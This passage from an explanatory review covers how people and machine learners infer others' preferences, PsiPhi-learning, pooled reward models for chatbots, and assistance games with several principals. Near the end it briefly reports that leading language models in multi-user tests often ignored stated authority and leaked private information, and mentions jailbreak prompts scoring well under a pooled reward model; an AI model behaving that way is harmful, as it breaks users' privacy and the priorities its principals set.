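Outcome inference fitted better than every rival in both conditions, and better than imitation for almost every participant. The two models differed most on the middle machine. The artificial players valued the three foods at evenly spaced amounts, so they chose their middle machine at a middling rate, and an observer who copied or inverted their preferences would do the same. But some participants liked their second food nearly as much as their favourite and others didn't, and their choices of the middle machine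 varied accordingly. An observer can use such tastes only if it has inferred what the machines contain, rather than just which machines the player prefers.

The scans suggested that participants judged the dissimilar player's choices by his tastes rather than their own. The researchers found no region where a value signal fell when he picked a machine that was good for him, as it should have if participants had used their own tastes. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that is often involved in thinking about other people's minds, activity rose with the machine's value to the player in both conditions. Participants in whom this signal was stronger with the dissimilar player also chose better for themselves after watching him (correlation 0.39). Activity around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes tracked how much each observed choice changed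 the estimated contents, but it did not predict how well people chose.

### Objections to the experiment and later evidence

One of the reviewers' objections, which the journal published with the replies, concerned the finding that people did worse overall with the dissimilar player. That finding rested on a one-tailed test with a p-value of 0.04. The usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, and the reviewers suspected that the researchers had switched tests because that result was not significant. Collette and colleagues replied that they had expected worse performance from the start, because learning from someone with different tastes should be harder. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for an overall difference remains weak.

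The reviewers also objected that the original brain analysis looked for effects in small spheres centred on locations from the laboratory's own earlier work. The researchers replaced it with a correction covering the whole brain, and their main results held. This answers the objection better than defending the chosen locations would have.

Another question was why imitation should leave choices of the middle machine unchanged. Collette and colleagues answered with the argument about evenly spaced values and with simulations showing that their method could identify which model had produced a given set of choices. But they acknowledge that the adjustment sizes in their model can absorb differences in how much people like each food, while the imitation models had no equivalent parameter for the middle food. Some of the advantage of outcome inference may come from this flexibility. A fairer comparison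 would have used an imitation model that included each participant's own liking for the middle food.

In Najar and colleagues' experiments, value shaping did better than inferring the demonstrator's values, but both players wanted the same thing, so copying a skilled demonstrator worked well. People may save the more demanding inference for situations where copying would fail.

People may also differ in which method they prefer. In an online task, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, found that many participants switched between learning from their own results and learning from other people, depending on which had recently predicted better, but others did not. Morishita and Suzuki describe earlier work suggesting that the brain similarly chooses between copying actions and inferring goals,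 favouring whichever is more reliable at the time. They also report a brain-stimulation study in which the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex influenced how far people imitated predictable partners, so activity in this region is not a reliable sign that someone is inferring outcomes.

### Deciding when a stranger is worth watching

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants did not know the other player's goal in advance. They played a treasure hunt on a grid with three chests, some of them behind red or blue barriers. To pass a barrier, a player needed an amulet of the same colour. Several wizards of each colour stood on the map, but only one of each colour had an amulet. Participants knew which chest to fetch but not which wizards had the amulets. The other player was controlled by a computer, which was given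 the amulets' locations and its own chest to fetch, either the same as the participant's or a different one.

On each turn, participants could pay a little to see the other player, an expert, take one step, or pay more to take a step themselves. Two players with different goals could still need the same amulet. If they wanted different chests that were both behind blue barriers, the participant could learn where to go by watching the expert walk to a blue wizard. If the expert turned towards an unobstructed chest, the participant had nothing more to learn by watching.

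The researchers' model first infers the expert's likely goals from its steps so far. It then simulates where the expert will go next and estimates how much the information from watching would shorten the observer's own route. The observer keeps watching only as long as it expects to save more than it loses by watching. Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people and excluded 16 who finished with negative scores. Across 54 versions of the game, the model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched.

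| Observer | Average cost per game, in points |
|---|---|
| Watches until the expert meets a wizard or stops | 86.0 |
| Weighs costs, but assumes the expert has the same goal | 83.7 |
| Infers the goal, but ignores the cost of watching | 78.9 |
| Infers the goal and weighs the costs | 76.7 |
| Human participants | 77.4 |

The averages alone can't distinguish the closest models, because their standard errors are about 4 points. People's reasoning is clearer on individual maps. On one, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, and for 7 steps after the experimenters added two more wizards who might have had the amulet. On another, they stopped after about 4 steps, once they could tell that the expert's route to its own chest would reveal nothing useful to them. An observer that didn't infer the expert's goal would have had to keep watching until the expert met a wizard or stopped moving. When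 participants needed a red amulet and the expert was after a blue one, most didn't watch at all.

Participants knew that the expert was fully informed and wanted one of only three chests. People often lack this kind of information in ordinary life. It made the game much less ambiguous than the slot machine task, where tastes were unknown and a swap was possible.

A learner can gain some knowledge of the world from another agent without inferring that agent's goals. Keßler and colleagues' simulated learners did not try to infer the expert's goals, but following it took them through parts of the grid that they could then map themselves.

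### Separating what exists from what someone wants

Most machine-learning problems are too large for an observer to list every possible goal and layout. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for learning from many agents who share an environment but want different things. Its example is a self-driving car surrounded by drivers with different destinations and habits. The car sees what the other drivers do but not their rewards, and it receives rewards of its own.

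The method splits each agent's reward into two parts:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w.

The features φ describe what happens when someone takes action *a* in situation *s*, and are the same for everyone. The preference vector w measures how much a particular agent cares about each feature. At the slot machines, the features are the amounts of chocolate, crisps and nuts. The chocolate lover's vector is (1, 0.5, 0) and the nut lover's is (0, 0.5, 1).

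An agent's successor features, written ψ(s, a), are the discounted totals of each feature it can expect if it takes action *a* now and then carries on as usual. They resemble the feature totals in Abbeel and Ng's method, but with a separate set for each possible first action. If later rewards lose 10% of their value per step, someone who always plays A can expect totals of 7 for chocolate, 2 for crisps and 1 for nuts. The value of this behaviour is ψ · w, which comes to 8 for the chocolate lover. To find what the same behaviour would be worth to the nut lover, the observer only needs to replace w, which gives 2.

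At first, the learner knows none of these quantities for the other agents. It estimates them by reducing two errors, or losses. The first is the loss used in behavioural cloning, with the policy given by a softmax over ψ · w. This loss is small when the agent's estimated totals and preferences make its recorded actions likely. The second is the inverse temporal difference loss, which makes the totals consistent with the features:

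‖ψ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)‖.

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount factor. What an agent gets on one step should equal its total from that step on, minus the discounted total from the next step on. For chocolate from machine A, that is 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7. Ordinary temporal difference learning estimates totals from known rewards, while this method infers the features from the totals.

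These two losses amount to an IRL method that fits many agents at once, but the usual ambiguity remains. Filos and colleagues prove that the learned features explain the demonstrations only up to potential shaping. They add another loss that makes φ · w match the rewards the learner receives, which ties the shared features to its own experience.

### Borrowing a plan without borrowing its purpose

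The learner chooses its own actions by a rule called generalised policy improvement. For every agent it has watched, and for itself, it estimates what each first action would be worth by its own preferences if it then carried on as that agent does. It takes the action with the highest estimate:

choose the *a* that maximises max over k of ψₖ(s, a) · w_own,

where k runs over the agents. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for the learner as any of the policies it borrows from.

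The learner can do better than it would by copying any one of the agents it watched. Suppose the nut lover has watched a chocolate lover who always plays A and a crisps lover who always plays B. Copying the chocolate lover would be worth 2 to it, and copying the crisps lover would be worth 5. But playing C once and then copying the crisps lover would be worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.25, so it plays C. The same calculation applies on every later turn, so it keeps playing C and earns a total of 7.5, although nobody showed it that plan. This works only if its estimate of what C yields is right, and such estimates are least reliable for actions that the demonstrators rarely took. To guard against overestimates, the method keeps two estimates and acts on the lower one.

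Filos and colleagues also limit how far the policy can fall short of the best one. With perfect estimates, the limit is

(2 / (1 − γ)) × φ_max × (distance from w_own to the closest demonstrator's w),

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. Errors in the estimates add further terms. The guarantee is useful when at least one demonstrator has similar preferences to the learner. For a nut lover who has watched only the chocolate lover, the limit is about 21, which is meaningless when the most it could earn is 7.5.

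### How PsiPhi-learning performed

On a simulated motorway, the learning car observed the five nearest cars. When those cars had the same goal as the learner, imitation methods learned fastest, and PsiPhi-learning was competitive with them. When the other cars had different preferred speeds, lanes and following distances, PsiPhi-learning clearly beat both the imitation methods and a standard reinforcement learner that ignored the other cars' actions. It also did best in a fruit-collecting game, where one of the three demonstrators avoided fruit and another acted at random.

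In another motorway test, the other cars stood still while the learner had to accelerate and reach a particular lane, so their demonstrations could only mislead. Imitation methods did very badly, but PsiPhi-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning because it always includes its own plan among those it compares, and so can reject a worthless demonstration. The researchers repeated each experiment only three times, and the cars with different preferences were still driving sensibly towards goals that the features could describe.

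Filos and colleagues tested how well the method inferred other agents' goals by training a new agent on the inferred rewards and scoring it on the demonstrators' true rewards. In the table, 1 is the score of an agent trained on the true rewards.

| Method | Roundabout | Coin-collecting grid | Fruit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL, which rewards matching the demonstrations | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
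| GAIL, which trains the learner against a network that spots differences | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The new method did best in the first two environments. In the fruit game, where the agent sees only raw pixels, every method achieved less than 40% of the possible score.

The researchers also used the coin grid to test what the learner could do when its own preferences changed. The demonstrators collected either red or green coins. The learner was given new goals, including one that penalised both colours, the opposite of what any demonstrator wanted. Before any practice on that goal, PsiPhi-learning scored −0.4 and SQIL scored −1. After one episode, PsiPhi-learning had the maximum score of 1 on all four goals tested, while SQIL had not improved and needed 100 episodes to catch up. The features already separated the colours, so the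 learner only had to estimate a new w from the rewards it received.

The learner's own experience also helped it understand the others. On the roundabout, behavioural cloning predicted other drivers' actions in new data slightly over 80% of the time. PsiPhi-learning did about as well from demonstrations alone, but reached about 95% when it could also act and receive rewards. The confounded slot machines show why this might happen. When the nut lover finds out what a machine contains, it also learns why someone else avoided it. After one play of A by a person of unknown tastes, the nut lover gives the list a 51% chance of being right. If it then plays C and gets nuts, that chance rises to 86%, and the chance that the person loves chocolate rises from 51% to 82%.

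PsiPhi-learning had an advantage over the participants in the scanner because its data included the situations that followed each action. It had to learn which visible things mattered to whom, without having to infer where food was hidden. It models every demonstrator as a softmax chooser who knows what its actions lead to, so it could infer the wrong preferences for someone who consistently confuses A with C. The original version needs a separate set of successor features for each demonstrator, so its computing demands become large when there are many of them, and it can't account for agents that react strategically to one another.

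### Later work on shared features

Researchers have since applied the division into shared features and personal preferences to language models. Developers usually train a single reward model on feedback from many people. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, such a model either disappoints the 49% every time or alternates and disappoints everyone about half the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, presents a model that instead learns features of answers from many raters and a short vector of weights for each person. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights.

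With ten comparisons from each new user, the model correctly predicted that user's other preferences about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose language models of the time, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. The 500 test users were artificial, and their preferences depended only on whether they liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length. This suits a model that adds up weighted features, and real people's reasons may not separate into such features.

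One comparison shows why it helps to observe people who disagree. The researchers also tried fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, which had learned from the same raters without distinguishing between them. This did no better than using no personal weights. Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a model will predict people outside its training data. Collecting more answers from the same raters can't remove all of that limit, and only adding raters can remove the rest. Unlike the nut lover, this system uses what it learns to serve the person, but both depend on separating what an option offers from what someone wants from it.

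*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) extended inverse temporal difference learning to agents that respond to one another. An animal may stay away from food because it doesn't want it, or because it expects a rival to get there first. The method calculates each agent's successor features by averaging over what that agent expects the others to do, and it estimates those expectations from the others' recorded behaviour. It also handles continuous movements, whereas the original method needed a short list of possible actions. From recordings of animals foraging together, it inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both for places and for being near one another. Zhang and colleagues say that behaviour alone cannot identify a single set of rewards when agents interact, so they look for rewards compatible with what the animals did and do not claim to have found the true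 ones.

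## Whom to learn from when people's values vary

PsiPhi-learning fits a separate set of preferences to each agent it watches, which takes a fair amount of data on each one. An observer in a crowd may see each person only once or twice. Such an observer could look for people whose tastes match its own and copy them, or learn from everyone but give their experience less weight than its own. It could also pool everyone's data and infer a single set of preferences, as developers often do when they build a system to serve many people.

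### Copying people with similar tastes

Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people use similarity of taste to decide whom to copy. In their online experiment, 150 adults in the UK moved around a grid collecting coloured gems. Each participant played under one of two scoring schemes, which set how many points each colour was worth, and lost a point for every step. Before playing a level, participants watched computer-controlled agents complete it, one with the participant's own scoring scheme and another with the alternative. Participants knew the values of the first three colours, so they could work out from the agents' choices which one shared their scheme.

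The experimenters then withheld information, so that participants had a reason to copy someone. One group of 72 people took the first two tests in the table, and the other 78 took the last.

| What participants didn't know | How many followed the agent with matching rewards |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72, in both levels |
| What the gems were worth | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| What the gems were worth, with agents they had no direct evidence about | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

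In the first test, participants could see only which way each agent set off. In the second, they saw everything, but the colours were new to them, so they had to assume that an agent who had shared their tastes so far would continue to. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compare this to ordering what a friend orders in a restaurant whose food you have never tried.

The third test required a longer chain of reasoning. Participants watched two new agents choose among gems of unknown value, and one of them made the same choices as the earlier agent who shared the participants' scheme. Participants then had to decide which new agent to follow when choosing among another set of unknown gems. They had never seen either new agent choose between gems whose values they knew, so they could compare tastes only indirectly, by assuming that agents come in groups whose members want the same things.

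Suppose two equally common groups have different favourites, and each agent picks its group's favourite 90% of the time. If a newcomer makes the same choice as a known ally, the chance that they belong to the same group rises from 50% to 82%. A second match, on different gems, raises it to 95%. If tastes varied independently from one gem to the next, an observer could learn nothing about the next set from these matches. An observer that assumes groups also needs less data, because it only has to work out which group a stranger belongs to, and can then infer the rest of the stranger's preferences from what it knows about the group.

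In the last level, participants did no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some were curious about the gem they had passed over in the level before. However, participants in the other condition also finished with two levels of unknown gems, and slightly more of them followed the matching agent in the second, so curiosity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 16 of the 78 described following the newcomer who resembled their earlier ally, although those who did scored higher (an average of 155 points, against 135). Over the whole experiment, 53 people mentioned choosing at random. The evidence that people reason through groups therefore comes mainly from one level, in which two thirds of participants chose correctly.

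Participants might also have thought that both agents wanted the same gems but one was bad at getting them. The instructions said the agents were equally capable, but the experiment did not check whether participants believed this.

### Giving other people's results less weight

An observer that learns only from the person whose values are closest to its own ignores what everyone else has found out. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) studied people who could learn something from everyone but would do badly by copying anyone exactly. Participants played an online game in groups of four, and each player had their own grid of 121 tiles. Neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards, and the four grids had a correlation of about 0.6, so the best areas were roughly the same for everyone but the best tile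 was not. Players had 14 choices per round and could see which tiles the others chose and what they earned. To explain why the grids were similar, the researchers told players that they were scientists collecting different salts from the same alien ocean.

In the researchers' Social Generalization model, a player estimates the value of each tile from results on nearby tiles, and treats other people's results as noisier measurements of its own rewards:

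noise in a result = σ²_own + s · σ²_social,

where s is 1 if the result came from someone else and 0 if the player obtained it. The player then favours tiles with high estimates, plus a bonus for tiles it is still unsure about. Value shaping and decision biasing change the appeal only of the tile that someone chose, while Social Generalization also changes the estimates for the tiles around it.

Suppose a newcomer to the slot machines expects each machine to be worth 0.5, and learns that machine A was worth 0.8 to someone else. If the social noise has three times the variance of the newcomer's initial uncertainty, and other noise is negligible, the newcomer's estimate moves a quarter of the way, to 0.58. Reports from a hundred people who all found A worth 0.8 would move it to 0.79. But if those people all love chocolate and the newcomer loves nuts, A is actually worth 0.20 to the newcomer.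 The model treats differences in taste as random errors that average out over many people, but the shared tastes of a hundred chocolate lovers do not average out. Extra noise can only weaken another person's evidence, not reverse it, so the model cannot make use of someone known to have opposite tastes. Witt and colleagues leave open whether people can learn from someone like that.

Everyone's rewards in the game were positively correlated, which favors the model. The researchers simulated evolution among different kinds of learners. Randomly drawn groups of four played a round, and the highest scorer passed on its strategy, with occasional mutations. After 500 generations, every population consisted entirely of Social Generalization learners, including populations that had started with none. Their social noise settled well above zero, so learners did better when they trusted others' results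 less than their own. In further simulations, the strategy remained the best at correlations as low as 0.2. When two simulated players had identical rewards, value shaping did equally well.

In the first experiment, with 128 people, Social Generalization also best described how participants played. When another player found a good tile, people became more likely to choose that tile, and their tendency to try the tiles next to it rose even more, which the rival models could not explain. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.1 for another 156 people, a model that ignored the other players fitted best. This suggests that people in the first experiment had not used the others' results simply because they were on the screen. A third experiment, with 132 people, alternated between group rounds and rounds played alone. People scored higher in the group rounds and explored less themselves,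 apparently because they let the others do some of the exploring.

People discounted one another's results too heavily. Among those whom the model described best in the first experiment, the estimated social noise, which measures this discounting, was nearly four times the level that evolved in the simulations. People in this group who discounted less earned more. Witt and colleagues suggest that relying mostly on one's own results may be a sensible way to save mental effort.

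Players could see what the others earned, so they never had to infer other people's values from their choices. The other players were also all about equally similar to them. In ordinary life, some people's tastes are much closer to ours than others' are, and the experiments do not show whether people would then learn only from those most similar to them or from everyone in proportion to similarity.

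### Learning whom to copy by trial and error

An observer may not know in advance how similar other people are, but it can find out whether copying them pays. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn how much to copy in the same way as they learn anything else about rewards. In their model, the expected value of an option is

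Q = s_item · w_item + s_others · w_others.

Here s_item describes the option, and s_others is the share of other people choosing it. The weights w reflect how well each has predicted reward so far. When an option that most people chose turns out better than expected, w_others rises, and when it turns out worse, w_others falls. A nut lover living among chocolate lovers would learn a negative w_others and avoid whatever is popular, without inferring what the others want.

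Six experiments with 1,941 people tested this. In the first, half the participants saw a majority that usually chose the rewarding option, and the rest saw one that usually chose the wrong option. Everyone then faced two new options. On the first choice, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed it, compared with 30% of those who had seen a misleading one. With four options instead of two, the figures were 73% and 14%. Results were similar when people saw how much others earned instead of what they chose. When both kinds of information were available but only one predicted reward, people relied on that one.

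The habit also carried over to a different task, in which people estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Those who had learned to trust the majority moved their estimates further towards the other person's (a median of 36% of the way, compared with 27%). In every experiment, this model fitted people's choices better than value shaping or a fixed tendency to copy.

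Carrying a habit over is useful only if the new crowd resembles the old one. If the nut lover moved to a town of nut lovers, it would at first avoid the machines it would enjoy. Like inverting a ranking, a negative weight also wrongly favours a machine that everyone avoids because it is broken.

### Fitting one reward to everyone

An observer that pools everyone's choices can infer preferences that nobody has. The slot-machine crowd of half chocolate lovers and half nut lovers plays A 41% of the time, B 19% and C 40%. An observer that assumes a single softmax chooser with a beta of 5 made these choices will infer that the chooser values chocolate 0.40 more than crisps, and nuts 0.46 more than crisps. This puts crisps last, although everyone in the crowd ranks them second. The inferred preferences fit the pooled shares perfectly, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong. It would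 judge A and C to be about 0.15 better than B for the average person, when all three machines are worth exactly 0.5 on average.

Reward models for chatbots have a similar problem, because their training data don't show who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that affects the feedback but that the model cannot see. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count:

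BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of the probability that a random rater prefers a to b.

This is a known voting rule that depends mostly on how many people prefer an option and gives too little weight to how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of students lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80% of students prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

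More data would not solve this, because anonymous comparisons don't show how strongly each rater cares. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X and 40% prefer Y, and that each rater always picks the answer they like better. If everyone's preference is equally strong, X is better on average. If Y's supporters care ten times as much, Y is better on average, but the comparisons are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to raters who choose with some randomness.

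Shirali and colleagues also show how pooling can favour a compromise that few people want. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
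| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but under softmax choice people pick them in 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so the pooled reward ranks them first. The ranking can also depend on which answers developers include in the comparisons. In another example, increasing a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

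Pooling is harmless if people's departures from the average are random and equally spread for every option, because the pooled reward then ranks the options in the same order as the average does. This condition fits raters who make careless mistakes better than raters who belong to groups with different values.

A developer can at least detect where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without labels showing which question each rater had answered. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced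 this to 13%, because answers that were helpful but harmful had a wide range. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### Finding groups with shared values

The slot-machine observer could have avoided its mistake by recording who played what. Two or three plays are usually enough to tell a chocolate lover from a nut lover. Several methods for language models also model groups of people with different preferences. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a reward function for each hidden subpopulation and varies the mix with the prompt. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a hidden type for each user and adjust the reward to it.

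Some methods also try to describe what people disagree about. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the meaning of a value from its importance to each person. Their method first learns a score for each value, such as how sustainable a car journey is, from experts' comparisons of pairs of examples. It then uses IRL to infer from each agent's behaviour how much weight that agent gives each value.

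In their example, a city route scores 1.8 for time and 2.0 for fuel, and a motorway scores 2.1 for time and 1.2 for fuel, where lower scores are better. For a driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, the totals are 5.6 and 5.4, so this driver takes the motorway even though time matters more to them. From this choice, an observer can conclude that the driver gives time less than 2.67 times the weight of fuel, since above that ratio the city route would be better. Choices between other routes would narrow the range.

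The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. This may be true of fuel use, but the researchers point out that people can take fairness to mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The method also assumes that values add up in fixed proportions and that agents choose rationally. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters and a simulated road network based on Shanghai's.

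*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. The algorithm assigns each agent to the group whose weights best explain its preferences, refits the weights and the shared meanings, and repeats. It looks for groups that represent their members accurately but differ clearly from each other. In a simulation with 15 firefighters who held five different sets of weights, it found four or five groups and used them to correctly predict 97% of the agents' preferences in new comparisons. With 28 drivers who held 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 91%. A few groups can therefore represent many individuals with a modest loss of accuracy, at least when the simulated agents behave as the method assumes.

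Another option is to define the groups in advance. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL separately to 190 US participants who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Participants played a cooking game in which they could give onions to another player, who had to walk further to get them. Helping left them less time to make their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The reward function learned from the Latino group assigned more value to the other player having an onion, and an AI agent trained on it also tended to share more in six new kitchen layouts.

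The researchers then applied the learned rewards to a different problem, in which an agent decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent trained on the Latino group donated more often. To transfer the rewards, the researchers specified by hand that "the other player has an onion" counts as a case of "the other agent has the resource". They did not test whether people from the two groups would differ in the same way when donating. The result therefore shows that a learned reward can be transferred to a new problem, but not that it predicts what either group would do there.

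The averages are also a poor guide to any one person, because the standard deviation within each group was more than twice the gap between the groups. That gap was statistically significant only in the first round, and participants who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third. An assistant that judged people by their group would often be wrong about them, and could do better by watching how they play. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system may pick up the prejudices of the community it learns from.

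### When pooling helps

Separate models for every person need more data than an observer usually has. Suppose it wants to predict how often someone will play A, and knows that the population average is 78%. If people typically differ from this average by an amount τ, using the average gives an error of about τ. Using only the person's own n plays gives an error of about √(0.78 × 0.22 / n). The person's own record becomes the better guide once

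n > 0.78 × 0.22 / τ².

This takes about 70 plays if people typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, but only four or five if they differ by 20. Pooling is therefore a good choice when people are similar or the observer has seen little of each person, which may be why a single set of weights for 25 taxi drivers predicted their routes fairly well.

The observer can also combine the two sources by starting with what it knows about the population and then learning about the individual. Suppose 80% of people love chocolate and 20% love nuts. Before seeing a new person play, an assistant should assume that they love chocolate. After one play of C, the chance that they love nuts rises from 20% to 79%, and after two it rises to 98%. A nut lover therefore gets the wrong machine only at first, whereas with a single pooled reward they would get it every time.

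A system may have to give everyone the same answer even when it has plenty of data. Shirali and colleagues mention cases in which the user's type is unknown, or in which accuracy and safety matter more than individual taste. Even then, developers can partly correct the pooled result if they know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, because this lets them estimate how much people disagree about each choice.

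*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooling people's preferences works less well the more things they disagree about. Suppose 70% of users prefer a formal tone, 70% prefer short answers and 70% prefer plain text, and that these preferences are unrelated. A model that follows the majority on all three will fully suit only about 34% of users.

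### Serving several people at once

When people have to share one outcome, an assistant that knows exactly what each of them wants must still decide how to trade off their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people with different rewards. The robot could maximise the sum of their rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off. These rules give different answers when the robot has to play one machine for two chocolate lovers and a nut lover.

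| Machine | Each chocolate lover | Nut lover | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A has the highest sum of scores, while B is best for the worst-off person. Observed choices don't fully determine which machine is best under either rule. Adding 0.5 to all the nut lover's scores would leave their choices unchanged, but it would make A the best machine for whoever is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums are unaffected by such changes. But a sum depends on the scale of each person's scores, which an observer can infer from choices only by knowing beta. Tripling the nut lover's scores and cutting their beta to a third would give C the highest sum without changing their choices. If an assistant assumes everyone has the same beta, that assumption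 therefore affects how much each person's wishes count.

People who know that a system is learning from them may also try to influence it. Suppose an assistant sets a room's temperature to the average of what two people choose when alone. One person likes 20 degrees and the other 24, so if both are honest, they get 22. But if the second person sets the thermostat to 28 when alone, the average rises to the 24 they want. Fickinger and colleagues show that someone can similarly exploit a common form of IRL by acting in ways that exaggerate their likes or dislikes, and that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that no acceptable rule removes this temptation in general, because the only rules that always reward honesty are those that let one person decide, those that allow only two outcomes, and random mixtures of these.

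The researchers' remedy is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the person making them. Someone who has to spend the evening at 28 degrees has a reason not to exaggerate. In their model, each person cares about

b × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does afterwards).

If b is large enough, people do best by being honest, whatever rule the robot uses. Smaller values also reduce the scope for manipulation. In an example with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences were open to manipulation when votes had no direct consequences, compared with a ninth when b was 1. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), studied a version of the problem close to the slot machine example, in which people first play for themselves and the robot then plays for everyone. There, too, misleading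 the robot means giving up some reward by playing a worse machine.

Current AI assistants have trouble with conflicting users even when someone has already decided whose wishes come first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks involving several users. In one, a chief executive asked the model to halt a project while an engineer asked it to continue, and the model had to follow the person with more authority. Leading models often failed to follow the stated priorities, and leaked more private information as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, which treats everyone who gives instructions as a single user. They leave to future work the harder task of weighing people's preferences when no rule determines who should prevail.

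## Acting on a person's values without adopting them

A robot that adopted the desires of the people it watches would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this flaw easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to increase the person's reward, and watching the person should change only its estimate of that reward. An assistant built this way would value a chocolate bar at 1 if the chocolate lover gets it and at 0 if the assistant keeps it.

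A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the person acts as if alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who expected the robot to help later would deliberately show it these things, and a helpful robot would ask about a button it didn't recognise.

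### The assistance game

To make room for teaching and asking, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human and the robot as two players in one game:

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of situations, A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next situation once both have acted. Both players receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on θ, one of a set Θ of possible preferences. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting situation and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Only the human knows θ, but both players see the situation and each other's actions. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

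Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can choose its best action from the current situation and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each θ, rather than the full history. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule listing an action for every possible θ. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so it faces an ordinary one-player problem with hidden information. In such problems, the current belief about the hidden fact contains everything useful from the past. For example, if an assistant has seen someone play A twice and B once, it can forget the order, because every order leaves it with the same belief about their tastes.

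This makes assistance games exponentially easier to solve than games in which both players have private information. Assistance games are still too hard to solve exactly in most realistic tasks.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper illustrates teaching with a two-step game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot, which initially treats every θ as equally likely, observes this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

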